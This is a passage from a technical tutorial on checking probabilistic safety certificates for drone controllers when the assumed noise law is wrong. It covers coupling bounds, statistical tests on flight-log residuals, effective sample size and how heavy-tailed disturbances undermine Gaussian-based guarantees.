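A small error in the noise law can cause a rise of 0.001 per step. B has to climb from 0.01 to 1 over one metre, so its slope is at least 0.99 per metre somewhere, and an average displacement there of about a millimetre per step in the wrong direction is enough. In total variation, an error of 0.001 is enough. A user can cap B at 1, and moving a probability of e between pushes then raises B's expected value by at most e. This gives a failure bound of 0.01 + N × e, which is the same as the coupling bound but derived from the certificate instead of from two drones.

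*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives examples of unmodelled errors. Its experiments take 16 pairs of controllers and certificates unchanged from Badings and colleagues and add disturbances such as a constant actuator bias of 0.06 to 0.10, fluctuating sensor offsets, or slips whose probability depends on the terrain. A small constant bias is an error of the millimetre kind. Slips can be a larger error in total variation. In the mildest setting their probability peaks at 25%, where they can change the law of the next state by up to 0.25, and N × e would reach 1 after four such steps.

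### When the bounds are loose

Could a better proof give slower growth than N × e? Reinforcement learning researchers have studied nearly the same question. Their simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's expected total reward when the model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. This error can grow with the square of the horizon (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) because a mistake at one step can affect the rewards at all later steps. A failure counts only once, so the error in a failure probability grows at most linearly.

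Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof overstates how model error grows over time. That proof adds a further share e of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead track the overlap between the real and modelled distributions, which retains at least a fraction 1 − e of its value at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1, a horizon of 100 steps and e = 0.01, the old bound on the error in expected total reward is 49.5 and theirs is 36.6.

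They also construct a system that attains the bound, which shows that no bound using only e and the horizon can be tighter. In the equivalent drone example, the drone never crashes in the model, but in reality an unmodelled gust destroys it with probability e at each step. Its real failure probability after N steps is therefore exactly 1 − (1 − e)^N. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that progress has to come from training better simulators rather than from tighter analysis of the error. For a certificate, the corresponding step is to learn more about the error than its maximum size.

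The effect of an error in the noise law depends heavily on where the error occurs. The survey gives a second version of the simulation lemma that averages the model's error over the data instead of taking the worst case. In the coupling argument, the chance that the two drones separate is also at most the sum, over all steps, of the average error at the states and histories the modelled drone visits. If the noise law is off by 0.01 only near the lane's edge, and the modelled drone spends one step in a thousand there, the average error is 0.00001. Over 100 steps, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure bound, compared with 63 using the worst-case error. The average has to be taken over the certified controller's own flights, and recordings made with a more cautious controller may include little data from near the lane's edge.

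Most errors also do less harm than a fatal gust. In the coupling argument, the drone counts as lost once it meets a single push that differs from the modelled one, but a working controller will usually bring it back to the centre line. Even without a controller, small errors may add up slowly. If the wind is independent and Gaussian, and the noise law is wrong only in its mean, with e = 0.001, the real and modelled sequences of pushes differ only in their average. The total variation distance between whole sequences then grows roughly with the square root of N. After 100 steps it is about 0.01, a tenth of what N × e allows.

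Verification researchers often replace a continuous Markov process with a finite one whose states are the cells of a grid. This makes the problem computable but deliberately changes the transition probabilities. In one standard bound, from *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the resulting error is at most the number of steps times the cell size, the Lipschitz constant of the transition density and the volume of the state space. Like N × e, this bound grows linearly with the horizon.

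Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, compared two such methods on a system with one state variable. Each step multiplies the state by a factor a, then adds a constant and Gaussian noise. They computed the probability that the state stays between 0 and 1 for ten steps.

| Method | Guaranteed error, a = 0.8 (converging) | Guaranteed error, a = 1.2 (diverging) |
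|---|---|---|
| Backward from the end of the run | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Forward from the initial distribution | 0.056 | 0.008 |

The backward method's error bound grows linearly with the number of steps. The forward method follows the probability density of the state, and each step in its bound multiplies the existing error by 1/a before adding a new one, so the errors compound for a = 0.8 and level off for a = 1.2. The two methods' results differed by only about 10⁻⁶, thousands of times less than either error bound. Such close agreement suggests that both were far more accurate than their bounds, although they could share a mistake.

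The certified bound may also be loose even when the noise law is correct. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give an example in which the state starts between 2 and 2.3, halves at each step and receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The unsafe set lies between 1.6 and 1.9, so the first step normally jumps over it, and landing inside requires noise of at least nine standard deviations. The true failure probability is below one in a billion billion. The best standard certificate they report, a polynomial of degree ten, bounds the failure probability at 61%, and one of degree three bounds it at 99.4%. This system could tolerate very large errors in its noise law before its true failure probability came near the certified bound, but none of the formulas above would show this.

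### Dependence between disturbances

All three tolerances apply to conditional laws, so they also cover wind that depends weakly on its own past. With the mildly clustered gusts of the previous section, the law just after a gust is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the noise law. The limit at the state with V = 2 is 0.057, so that state passes. With the strongly clustered gusts, the distance is 0.3 and the state fails.

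The overall frequencies of the strongly clustered wind still match the noise law exactly, but its conditional laws are at distance 0.3 from the noise law after a gust and about 0.016 otherwise. Gusts occur in 5% of steps, so the average distance is 0.03 per step, and the coupling bound gives no guarantee after 34 steps, or 3.4 seconds of flight.

Real gusts can be worse than this example. If a gust lasts two seconds, the push during one tenth of a second almost determines the push during the next. The conditional law of the next push given the last one is then concentrated around the last push, so its total variation distance from any noise law that covers the whole range of the wind is close to 1.

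## Testing the assumptions on logged data

Engineers can check whether real gusts last that long against flight data. Most drones record their position, speed and motor commands many times a second, and these logs can be used to test the assumptions behind a certificate. To do this, engineers compute the disturbances from the log, keep the flights separate, plot the results, run the tests, and write down which questions remain open.

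### Computing the residuals

Few small drones carry a wind sensor, so engineers infer the disturbance from the motion, by the same subtraction that supplies samples for a certificate. The result is called the residual:

r(t) = measured x(t+1) − f(measured x(t), u(t), 0)

Here u(t) is the control input the drone recorded. If the disturbance w(t) is additive and the model and sensors are perfect, the residual equals w(t). If the disturbance enters f in some other way, the engineer must solve for a value of w(t) that gives the measured next state, and there may be more than one.

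*Residual Dynamics Learning for Trajectory Tracking for Multi-rotor Aerial Vehicles* (2023) computes a residual acceleration by subtracting the modelled velocity from the measured velocity and dividing by the time step. *MPC with Learned Residual Dynamics with Application on Omnidirectional MAVs* (2022) takes linear acceleration from the drone's onboard motion sensor instead.

Sensor errors also enter the residuals. If the drone measures its position 1 cm too far to the right at one step, the residual that ends at that step is 1 cm too large and the next one is about 1 cm too small. Independent position errors therefore make neighbouring residuals negatively correlated, and the correlation reaches −0.5 when there is no wind. A correlation near −0.5 in the logged data suggests that the residuals consist mostly of sensor error.

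### Keeping flights separate

Readings from the same flight share weather, battery and sensor calibration, so an engineer who fits the noise law to some readings and checks it on others should split the data by whole flights. Otherwise, the check tests the law on flights it was fitted to, which gives little evidence of how well it describes new flights.

*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (Shulman, 2026) measured this effect on 106 recordings of a 27-gram quadrotor. Shulman trained neural networks to predict its motion, with and without access to pieces of the flights used for evaluation. Access reduced the position error after one second from 0.299 to 0.262 metres (12%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero, so the result was negative under the rule he had fixed in advance. The intervals at half a second and two seconds excluded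 zero. The evidence suggests that using pieces of the same flights for training and evaluation makes a model look better than it is, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The engineer should also keep data from different flights separate within each test and compute correlations only between readings from the same flight. Joining two logs end to end creates a jump that can look like a change in the wind.

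### Plotting before testing

Four plots reveal many problems: the residuals against time, their autocorrelation against the time lag, their histogram, and the residuals against the drone's position. In *Statistical Dependence Analyses of Operational Flight Data Used for Landing Reconstruction Enhancement*, Höhndorf, Nagler and colleagues (2022) plotted residuals from 24 airline landings. The residuals measured sensor error, not wind, but the model made the familiar assumptions that they had a mean of zero, were Gaussian and were independent over time. In the plots, the mean was far from constant, neighbouring residuals were strongly correlated, and calm periods alternated with noisy ones.

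A histogram may also have several peaks, which no Gaussian noise law can reproduce. *DroneDiffusion* (2024) tested for this on 100 segments of a real quadrotor flight by measuring how far the data were from the nearest single-peaked distribution. The combined p-values were below 0.03 in all three dimensions, meaning that results at least this extreme would have a probability below 3% if the data came from single-peaked distributions. But the usual p-values for this test assume independent samples. A slowly changing wind can stay near one value and then another, producing several peaks in a short segment even if its long-run distribution has only one.

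For each test below, the last column gives the threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Rejects when |
|---|---|---|
| Ljung–Box, 20 lags | Residuals are independent | Q > 31.4 |
| Ljung–Box on squares, 20 lags | Residuals are independent | Q > 31.4 |
| KPSS | Series is stationary around a fixed mean | Statistic > 0.463 |
| Unit root (Dickey–Fuller) | Series is a random walk | t-ratio < −2.86 |
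| Change point (cumulative sum) | Mean never changes | Statistic > 1.36 |
| Peaks over threshold | Tail is no heavier than exponential | Shape ξ is over 1.64 standard errors above 0 |
| Breusch–Pagan, 4 explanatory variables | Noise variance is the same everywhere | n × R² > 9.49 |

An engineer who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Running each test at the 0.5% level keeps that chance below 5%.

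### Independence over time

The Ljung–Box test combines the autocorrelations at several time lags into one number. If r_k is the correlation between residuals k steps apart, n is the number of residuals and m is the number of lags, then

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_m²/(n − m)]

If the residuals are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, whose mean is m. If the engineer fitted g parameters of a time-series model to the same data, MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* recommends m − g degrees of freedom.

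For the strongly clustered gusts in the earlier example, we can mark each step 1 if it has a gust and 0 otherwise. The correlation between neighbouring steps is the probability of a gust after a gust minus the probability of a gust after a step without one, which is 0.3 − 0.037, or about 0.26. In a one-minute log of 600 steps, this lag-one correlation alone adds about 41 to Q, so the test usually detects the clustering. For the mildly clustered gusts, the correlation is only 0.03, which is within two standard errors of zero until the log has about 4,000 steps.

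Including more lags does not always make Q better at detecting dependence. Ljung and Box (1977), in *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*, fitted too simple a model to simulated series of 100 values. In one case, Q detected the problem in 29% of the series with 10 lags and 24% with 30, while a test aimed at the missing term detected it in 60%. An engineer who expects a particular kind of dependence should test for it directly.

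### Uncorrelated disturbances can be dependent

Autocorrelation measures only whether a large push to the right tends to be followed by another push to the right or by one to the left. If a strong push makes another strong push more likely, but each push is equally likely to go either way whatever happened before, every autocorrelation is zero even though the pushes are dependent.

A certificate can fail if the variance of the disturbance changes over time, even when the overall variance is correct. Let V(x) = x², and suppose a drone moves according to x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), where w(t) has mean zero and variance 0.1. At x = 1, the expected next value of V is 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91, so V falls on average. Suppose instead that the variance is 0.28 during rough spells, which make up a quarter of the time, and 0.04 otherwise. The overall variance is still 0.1, but in a rough spell the expected next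 value of V at x = 1 is 0.81 + 0.28 = 1.09, so V rises on average.

The Ljung–Box test can detect such spells if the engineer applies it to the squared residuals, because large squares tend to follow one another during a spell. *Bootstrapping a Powerful Mixed Portmanteau Test for Time Series* (2020) attributes this version to McLeod and Li, who showed that the same chi-squared distribution applies.

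In other cases, past disturbances even help predict the direction of the next one. Shao (2009), in *Testing for white noise under unknown dependence and its applications to goodness-of-fit*, gives an example of a sequence in which each value is a fresh random number plus a multiple of the product of the previous two random numbers. All of the sequence's autocorrelations are zero. Passing the test on both the residuals and their squares therefore doesn't prove independence.

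Rough spells also affect the test on the plain residuals, because its critical values assume independence. Shao cites work showing that these values can mislead when the data are uncorrelated but dependent. *Distribution of residual autocorrelations for multiplicative seasonal ARMA models* (2019) shows that the correct values then have to come from the data, and *A Max-Correlation White Noise Test for Weakly Dependent Time Series* (2016) computes them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the data at random. A rejection counts against a certificate that assumes i.i.d. noise whether the pushes themselves are correlated or only their sizes are, but an engineer who wants to repair the noise law needs to know which of the two it is.

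### Stationarity

The KPSS test, named after the initials of its four inventors, adds up the deviations from the mean. Let S(t) be the sum of the first t deviations. If the mean is constant, the deviations largely cancel, but if it drifts, they build up. The statistic is

[S(1)² + S(2)² + … + S(n)²] / (n² × s²)

where s² is the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance multiplied by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), and ρ_k is the true autocorrelation at lag k. Using the ordinary variance instead would make correlated but stationary wind look as if it were drifting.

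A unit-root test has the opposite null hypothesis to KPSS: the series is a random walk, with no level to return to. The test regresses each change in the residual on the residual's present value, usually with some earlier changes as extra variables. In a stationary series, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, so the slope is negative. The test statistic is the slope divided by its standard error. If the unit-root test rejects and KPSS does not, the log is consistent with a stationary series. If neither rejects, the log is probably too short to tell whether the series is stationary.

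A change-point test checks for a sudden shift. One version divides the largest absolute value of S(t) by s√n and estimates the time of the change as the step where that maximum occurs. It can easily miss a change close to the start or end of the log.

All three tests concern the mean. If the wind becomes twice as variable in the afternoon but keeps the same average, the tests may not detect the change, so the engineer should also run them on the squared residuals. Wind that shifts over several hours looks constant in every ten-minute log, so detecting changes slower than a flight requires comparing logs from different flights.

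### Heavy tails

The Hill estimator assumes that, for large x, the probability of a push greater than x falls off as x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. If X₁, X₂, … are the sizes of the residuals in descending order, the estimate of 1/α is the average of ln(X_i / X_(k+1)) over the k largest values, for a chosen k.

This formula gives a finite α even for Gaussian data, which have no power-law tail. For values beyond three standard deviations it gives about 11, and beyond four, about 19. The engineer should therefore plot the estimate for many values of k. If α keeps rising as the cutoff moves outwards, the power law is probably wrong.

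The peaks-over-threshold method covers light tails as well. It takes the pushes above a threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale is β, and the shape ξ is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. The formula may not fit if the threshold is too low, but setting it too high leaves little data.

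With 100 independent gusts above the threshold and a true ξ of zero, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2. If pushes exceed u once in a thousand steps, the push size exceeded with probability 10⁻⁸ per step is 4.5β above u for ξ = −0.2, 11.5β above u for ξ = 0, and 45β above u for ξ = 0.2, and the data are compatible with all three.

Certificates for sub-Gaussian noise need a value for σ. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025) estimated σ from 5,000 samples by replacing the expectation in the definition with a sample average. They had truncated their simulated noise, so a valid σ existed. On real data, the formula returns a finite σ for any finite dataset, so a finite estimate doesn't rule out heavy tails. A gust with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each independent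 sample would also be missing from 5,000 samples 61% of the time.

An apparent heavy tail may come from changing conditions. When Höhndorf and colleagues divided each residual by an estimate of the standard deviation at that moment, the errors of one altitude sensor became almost perfectly Gaussian. The heading errors kept a sharp peak and fat tails, possibly because the estimate adapted too slowly.

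### Dependence on the state or the control input

The engineer can test whether the noise depends on the state by regressing the squared residuals on the state and the control input. For the drone, the explanatory variables might be its offset from the centre line, the square of that offset, its speed and its tilt. The usual form of the Breusch–Pagan test multiplies the number of residuals, n, by R², the share of the variation that the regression explains. If the variance is constant, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per explanatory variable.

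The squared offset matters because the noise may be strongest at both edges of the lane. A straight line fitted to such data would have a slope near zero, and the test would miss the effect.

The same regression on the plain residuals shows whether their mean depends on the state. But a two-second gust pushes the drone to the right and keeps pushing it once it is there, so the residuals point right whenever the drone is on the right, even if the wind is the same across the whole lane. An engineer should therefore model the correlation over time before concluding that the wind depends on position.

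The effects of state and input are also hard to separate. The drone's network always outputs the same tilt at a given offset and speed, so its log contains no other tilts to compare. A different controller may produce different disturbances at the same states. The paper on omnidirectional drones describes a controller that can send different motor commands in the same state, which produce different residuals. That controller generally did not include the paper's learned residual model.

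### When a test finds nothing

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. A one-minute log of the mildly clustered gusts will usually pass the Ljung–Box test because it is too short for the test to detect the autocorrelation. A ten-hour log of the same wind will almost certainly fail, even though the drone state in the earlier example still met the expected-decrease condition. The p-value depends on both the length of the log and the strength of the autocorrelation, but only the strength affects whether the certificate holds.

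An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The engineer chooses the largest acceptable error in advance, for example from the tolerances in the previous section, and the null hypothesis is that the real error is at least that large. Rejecting the null hypothesis supports the claim that the error is acceptable. If the error can be positive or negative, the test passes at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. A short log gives a wide interval, so the test fails.

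An equivalence test can also use the certificate itself. In the mildly clustered wind, when V was 2 just after a gust, the next value averaged 1.83, with a standard deviation of 1.87. The engineer wants to show that this average is below 2. With 330 independent examples of this situation, the upper 95% confidence limit falls below 2 about half the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,000 examples. A pass covers only this situation, and the engineer would have to group similar states to get that many examples.

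### The rule of three

The 3/n limit for failure-free simulations, known as the rule of three, also applies to events that never occurred in n independent steps of a log. At 95% confidence, ruling out an unmodelled gust with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per step, the error that doubled a one-in-a-million failure bound in the previous section, therefore takes

3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸

independent steps without such a gust. At 50 readings per second, that is 69 days of continuous flight. A single occurrence raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ steps, or 110 days.

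Using the data to choose a certificate requires even more samples. For the sampled certificate with 15 coefficients, the formula of Wu and colleagues gives 3.6 × 10⁹ independent samples at ε = 10⁻⁸ and 95% confidence, twelve times as many as the rule of three. Collecting them at 50 readings per second would take 2.3 years, even if every reading were independent.

### Effective sample size

Readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart are not independent if gusts last for seconds. For an average, the effective sample size is the number of independent readings that would give the same precision:

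n_eff = n / [1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)]

Suppose the correlation between two pushes decays exponentially with a correlation time of two seconds, so that ρ_k = exp(−k/100) at 50 readings per second. About 200 readings are then equivalent to one independent reading, so the 180,000 readings from an hour of flight are equivalent to only 900 independent ones. At ten readings per second, the ratio is about 40 to one, and the hour's 36,000 readings are again equivalent to 900. Faster logging adds almost no information because each independent reading takes about four seconds of flight.

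To show that the average push is within 1 mm of the noise law's, the 90% confidence interval has to fit between −1 and 1 mm. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 20 mm, this takes at least 1,082 independent readings, or 72 minutes of flight. (The Wasserstein distance may still exceed 1 mm, since two distributions can have the same mean and different shapes.)

Dividing by 200 would be wrong for rare events, because the formula uses the correlation of all pushes, most of them ordinary, and extreme pushes may cluster either more or less strongly than ordinary ones. Applying the formula to the 69 days would give 38 years, but there is no good reason to trust that number.

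The engineer should group extreme readings that belong to the same gust, for example by counting a new gust only after the readings have stayed below the threshold for five seconds. This is called declustering. Only the largest reading from each gust then goes into the peaks-over-threshold fit.

Declustering counts each gust as one event. If gusts start independently of each other, 69 days without one put the probability that such a gust starts at any given step below 10⁻⁸, however long each gust lasts. This figure is enough to bound the chance that a flight beginning in calm air meets one. If each gust lasts two seconds, or 100 steps, showing that the fraction of time spent in gusts is also below 10⁻⁸ takes 100 times as long, or 19 years.

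Dangerous gusts may also come in storms, in which case the relevant sample size is the number of storms. If the 69 days included only three storms and none produced such a gust, up to 63% of storms could produce one, at 95% confidence.

### The traps of closed-loop data

A working controller avoids the states where the certificate most needs checking. If the drone spends one step in a thousand near the lane's edge, an hour of flight at ten steps per second gives 36 steps there, probably from only a few visits. Even if all 36 were independent, a harmful effect that never appeared among them could still have a probability of 8% per step.

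Engineers can collect more of this data deliberately. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) describes flights of a small quadrotor in front of a bank of fans. Some flights were in uniform airflow. In others, the quadrotor moved half a metre to either side through the wake of an obstacle, where the disturbance varied with position. Engineers could not have detected this variation from the uniform-flow logs alone.

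Logs from an earlier controller cover only the places where that controller flew. Ao and colleagues simulated a rocket landing in which the noise was seven times stronger near the ground. They computed 95% error bounds from 100,000 simulated landings, then tested the bounds on landings with different control inputs. At the worst moment of the landing, the bounds contained the error in only 64% of cases, so the large sample did not make up for the change in control inputs. In a simpler mass-and-spring system, the same procedure achieved 94.8%.

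Many autopilots log a state estimate that has already been filtered, which can make disturbances look more dependent and less extreme than they were. For example, a filter that averages the last five readings of otherwise independent noise creates a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring values. It also cuts a single push of five standard deviations to one fifth of its size, which is only 2.2 standard deviations of the smoothed noise.

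Calculated signals can also introduce dependence between components. Höhndorf and colleagues had no direct recordings of the aircraft's rotation rates, so they computed the rates from its measured angles. The residuals of the angles and rates were related because errors in the angles carry over to the rates. Raw sensor data, saved before any filtering, avoid these effects, but the engineer still has to account for the sensor's own errors.

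### Recording what remains open

The test record should give the number of flights, the weather, the controller, and the effective sample size behind each conclusion. Suppose the log contains 60 ten-minute flights at 10 steps per second, all in summer, with no unmodelled gusts. The correlation time is 2 seconds, and the drone came near the lane's edge on 20 separate occasions.

| Question | What the log supports | What remains open |
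|---|---|---|
| Average push | Standard error about 1% of the push's standard deviation | The average in other seasons |
| Unmodelled gusts | Fewer than 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ starts per step, at 95% confidence | Rarer gusts |
| Events near the edge | An event never seen there has a probability below 14% per visit | Rarer events, and states closer to the edge |
| A new controller | Noise at the states and inputs that both controllers use | Noise everywhere else |

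The limit on unmodelled gusts allows a 0.5% chance of meeting one during a one-minute flight. This is 5,000 times the failure probability that a 99.9999% certificate allows.

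## Disturbances with heavy tails

The noise distribution also assigns a probability to gusts too rare to appear in any flight log. That probability comes from the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, and most certificates are based on a light tail.

### Light tails and the safety margin

For sub-Gaussian noise, E[exp(s·w)] is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every s, which leads to a bound on large pushes. For positive s, a push w exceeds τ exactly when exp(s·w) exceeds exp(s·τ). By Markov's inequality, which is Ville's inequality for a single time, the probability is at most exp(s²σ²/2 − s·τ). The best choice of s is τ/σ², which gives

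P(w > τ) ≤ exp(−τ²/(2σ²))

A push therefore exceeds a margin of σ × √(2 ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. This margin is 3.0σ for δ = 1% and only 5.3σ for δ = one in a million. If the engineer knows only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of √(1/δ) standard deviations, which is 10 standard deviations for δ = 1% and 1,000 for one in a million.

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, use this slow growth in a method they call set erosion. They compare the real system with a noise-free copy that starts in the same state, and compute a distance r such that the two are unlikely ever to be more than r apart. They then remove a strip of width r from the edge of the safe set. If the noise-free copy stays inside the smaller set, the real system stays inside the original safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the noise-free copy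 is deterministic, any verifier for deterministic systems can check it.

The noise must be additive and sub-Gaussian, and the dynamics must have a known Lipschitz constant L. Without noise, two copies of the system then end each step at most L times as far apart as they began it. For one state variable and N steps, the margin is

r = σ × √((1 − L^(2N)) / (1 − L²)) × √(2 ln(2N/δ))

The first root adds up the remaining effects of all past disturbances. The second converts the failure probability into a number of standard deviations, and it includes N because the method divides δ equally among the steps. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, no bound for a single time step can grow more slowly with 1/δ.

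In one experiment, the system was x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + w(t), with Gaussian noise of variance 0.001. The state started at zero and had to stay between −R and R for 100 or 200 steps. The set-erosion bound was close to the failure rate in three million simulated runs, and much tighter than the best earlier bound the researchers knew of. For 100 steps, the formula gives R = 0.93 at a failure probability of 1%, 1.12 at 0.01% and 1.29 at one in a million. R therefore grows by less than 40% as the failure probability falls by a factor of 10,000.

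They also certified a failure probability of at most 0.01% for a wheeled vehicle driving past three obstacles, and the vehicle hit none of them in 20,000 simulated runs. By the rule of three, that many runs without a failure can only bound the failure probability at 0.015%, with 95% confidence. In *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Ma and Chen (2025) applied set erosion to a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with a 99.9% safety guarantee over 2,000 steps. All 1,000 of their runs were safe. All of these tests used Gaussian noise.

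### The same variance with a heavier tail

The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom looks much like a Gaussian near its centre, but its tail follows a power law, so the probability of a disturbance larger than x falls off as 1/x³. The next table shows the probability of exceeding a given number of standard deviations on one side, with both distributions scaled to the same variance.

| Standard deviations | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
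|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻² |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

When the limit is two standard deviations, a Student t disturbance is slightly less likely to exceed it than a Gaussian one. When the limit is five, the Student t disturbance is more than 5,000 times as likely to exceed it. In a one-minute flight of 600 steps, the chance of at least one push to the right of more than five standard deviations is 0.02% under the Gaussian and 62% under the Student t.

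A safety factor on σ does not solve this. If the engineer doubles σ, the probability of a push of ten true standard deviations is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ under the Gaussian, but it is still about 700 times that under the Student t. No finite σ is large enough, because E[exp(s·w)] is infinite for the Student t at every s except zero.

If the linear system in the experiment had Student t noise with the same variance of 0.001, a single disturbance larger than R would move the state from zero to outside the interval. An exit in one step would be at least as likely from any other state in the interval, so the probability of at least one such disturbance in 100 steps would be a lower bound on the failure probability.

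| Certified failure probability | R | Failure probability with Student t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 | At least 0.17% |
| 0.01% | 1.12 | At least 0.09% |
| 0.0001% | 1.29 | At least 0.06% |

The lower limit doesn't contradict the 1% claim, but the 0.01% claim is too low by a factor of at least nine and the one-in-a-million claim by a factor of more than 600. Widening the interval from 1.12 to 1.29 was supposed to make failure 100 times rarer, but it reduces the chance of a fatal push by only about a third.

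### What each certificate needs from the tail

The expected-decrease condition uses the average of V at the next step, which may be infinite under heavy-tailed noise. If the probability that the disturbance w exceeds x in magnitude falls off as x^(−α), the average of |w|^m is finite only when m is less than α. So the faster V grows with distance, the lighter the tails must be for the certificate to apply.

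| Growth of V far from the target | What must be finite | Power-law tails allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At most linear, as for a network with a Lipschitz constant | Mean size of a push | α > 1 |
| Quadratic | Variance | α > 2 |
| Polynomial of even degree m | m-th moment | α > m |
| Exponential | E[exp(s·w)] for some s above zero | None |
| V capped at 1/(1 − p) | Nothing | All |

In the earlier example with V(x) = x² and x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), the expected next value of V is 0.81x² plus the variance of w. If the variance is infinite, the condition fails at every state, however good the controller is. If it is finite, the certified probability depends only on its size, so Gaussian and Student t noise of equal variance give the same result. The bound is valid for both, so it has to be loose enough to cover the heavier tail.

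The degree-ten polynomial that Oumer and colleagues found for their Gaussian example would need α above 10. The logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues belong in the exponential row because V is the exponential of a neural network. Without their assumption that the noise space is bounded, the expected value of V could be infinite under any power law.

Capping V makes its expected value finite but does not make the drone safer. With p = 99.99%, the cap is 10,000. If a push with probability 0.0016 throws the drone into the unsafe set, it adds 16 to the expected next value of V. The condition then fails wherever V is below 16, so the verifier correctly rejects the certificate.

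*Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) relaxes the sub-Gaussian condition by requiring it only for s near zero. This allows tails that decay exponentially but still excludes all power-law tails. The paper applies the relaxed condition to the state of a system with randomly varying dynamics, where the variation multiplies the state and can itself make the tails heavier. The additive noise must still be sub-Gaussian.

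Continuous-time methods may assume light tails through their choice of noise model. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) uses Brownian motion, which has Gaussian increments and never jumps. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) extends the method from single times to whole trajectories and keeps the same noise model in continuous time.

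### How a bounded noise space hides the tail

A noise distribution truncated to fit a compact noise space is bounded, so it has finite moments of all orders and, once centred, is sub-Gaussian. This holds even if the original distribution was a Student t. But the certificate covers only the truncated distribution.

Let q be the probability that a real push falls outside the noise space. The total variation distance between the real law and the truncated law is exactly q, so the coupling argument for wrong probabilities gives

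P(failure within N steps) ≤ certified failure probability + N × q

For a reach-avoid certificate, V(x(0))/ε again takes the place of N.

Suppose the noise space ends at five standard deviations on either side, and a certificate guarantees 99.99% safety for 600 steps. For Gaussian noise, N × q is 0.03%, so the repaired claim is 99.96%. For the Student t, N × q is 1.9, so the repaired claim guarantees nothing, and about 86% of flights would contain at least one push that the certificate doesn't cover.

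Reducing N × q to 0.01% requires a noise space that extends to 5.2 standard deviations for the Gaussian and 137 for the Student t. A grid-based verifier must therefore cover 26 times the range in each noise component for the Student t. A sub-Gaussian method needs a much larger σ, at least 21 times the standard deviation for the Student t truncated at 137 standard deviations. An engineer could easily miss this, because the largest of 5,000 samples typically lies only about 13 standard deviations from the mean. The method of Ao and colleagues would estimate σ from those samples at around three standard deviations.

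### Why one shock is enough

Light-tailed and heavy-tailed noise cause failures in different ways. In the linear system with Gaussian noise, a single push of 1.12 would be 35 standard deviations and is practically impossible. The most likely way to reach 1.12 within 100 steps is a long run of pushes in the same direction, each smaller than one standard deviation. A controller has many chances to respond to such a drift.

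When disturbances have a power-law tail, an extreme total disturbance is far more likely to come from one very large shock than from many moderate ones. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) states the general rule that, far out in the tail, a sum of independent heavy-tailed terms has the same distribution as its largest term. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2023) extends the analysis to dynamical systems, including cases where a rare event requires several large shocks.

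The push w(t) moves the drone before the network reads the state again. If a single push is large enough to carry the drone out of the lane, a policy can only guard against it by keeping the drone further from the edge beforehand. A rough check on any certificate is therefore to multiply the number of steps by the probability of a push longer than the distance to the edge. If the result exceeds the certified failure probability, the certificate is wrong for that noise.

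Because a drone has mass, though, real wind cannot move it two metres in a tenth of a second. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* similarly warns that finite speeds cut off the far tail in physical systems, and that correlations require a different form of the principle. A dangerous wind shock is likely to be a gust that lasts for many steps, so the controller has time to respond, but the disturbances are no longer independent. A sensor glitch or a collision with a bird can still act within a single step.

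### Choosing an assumption about the tail

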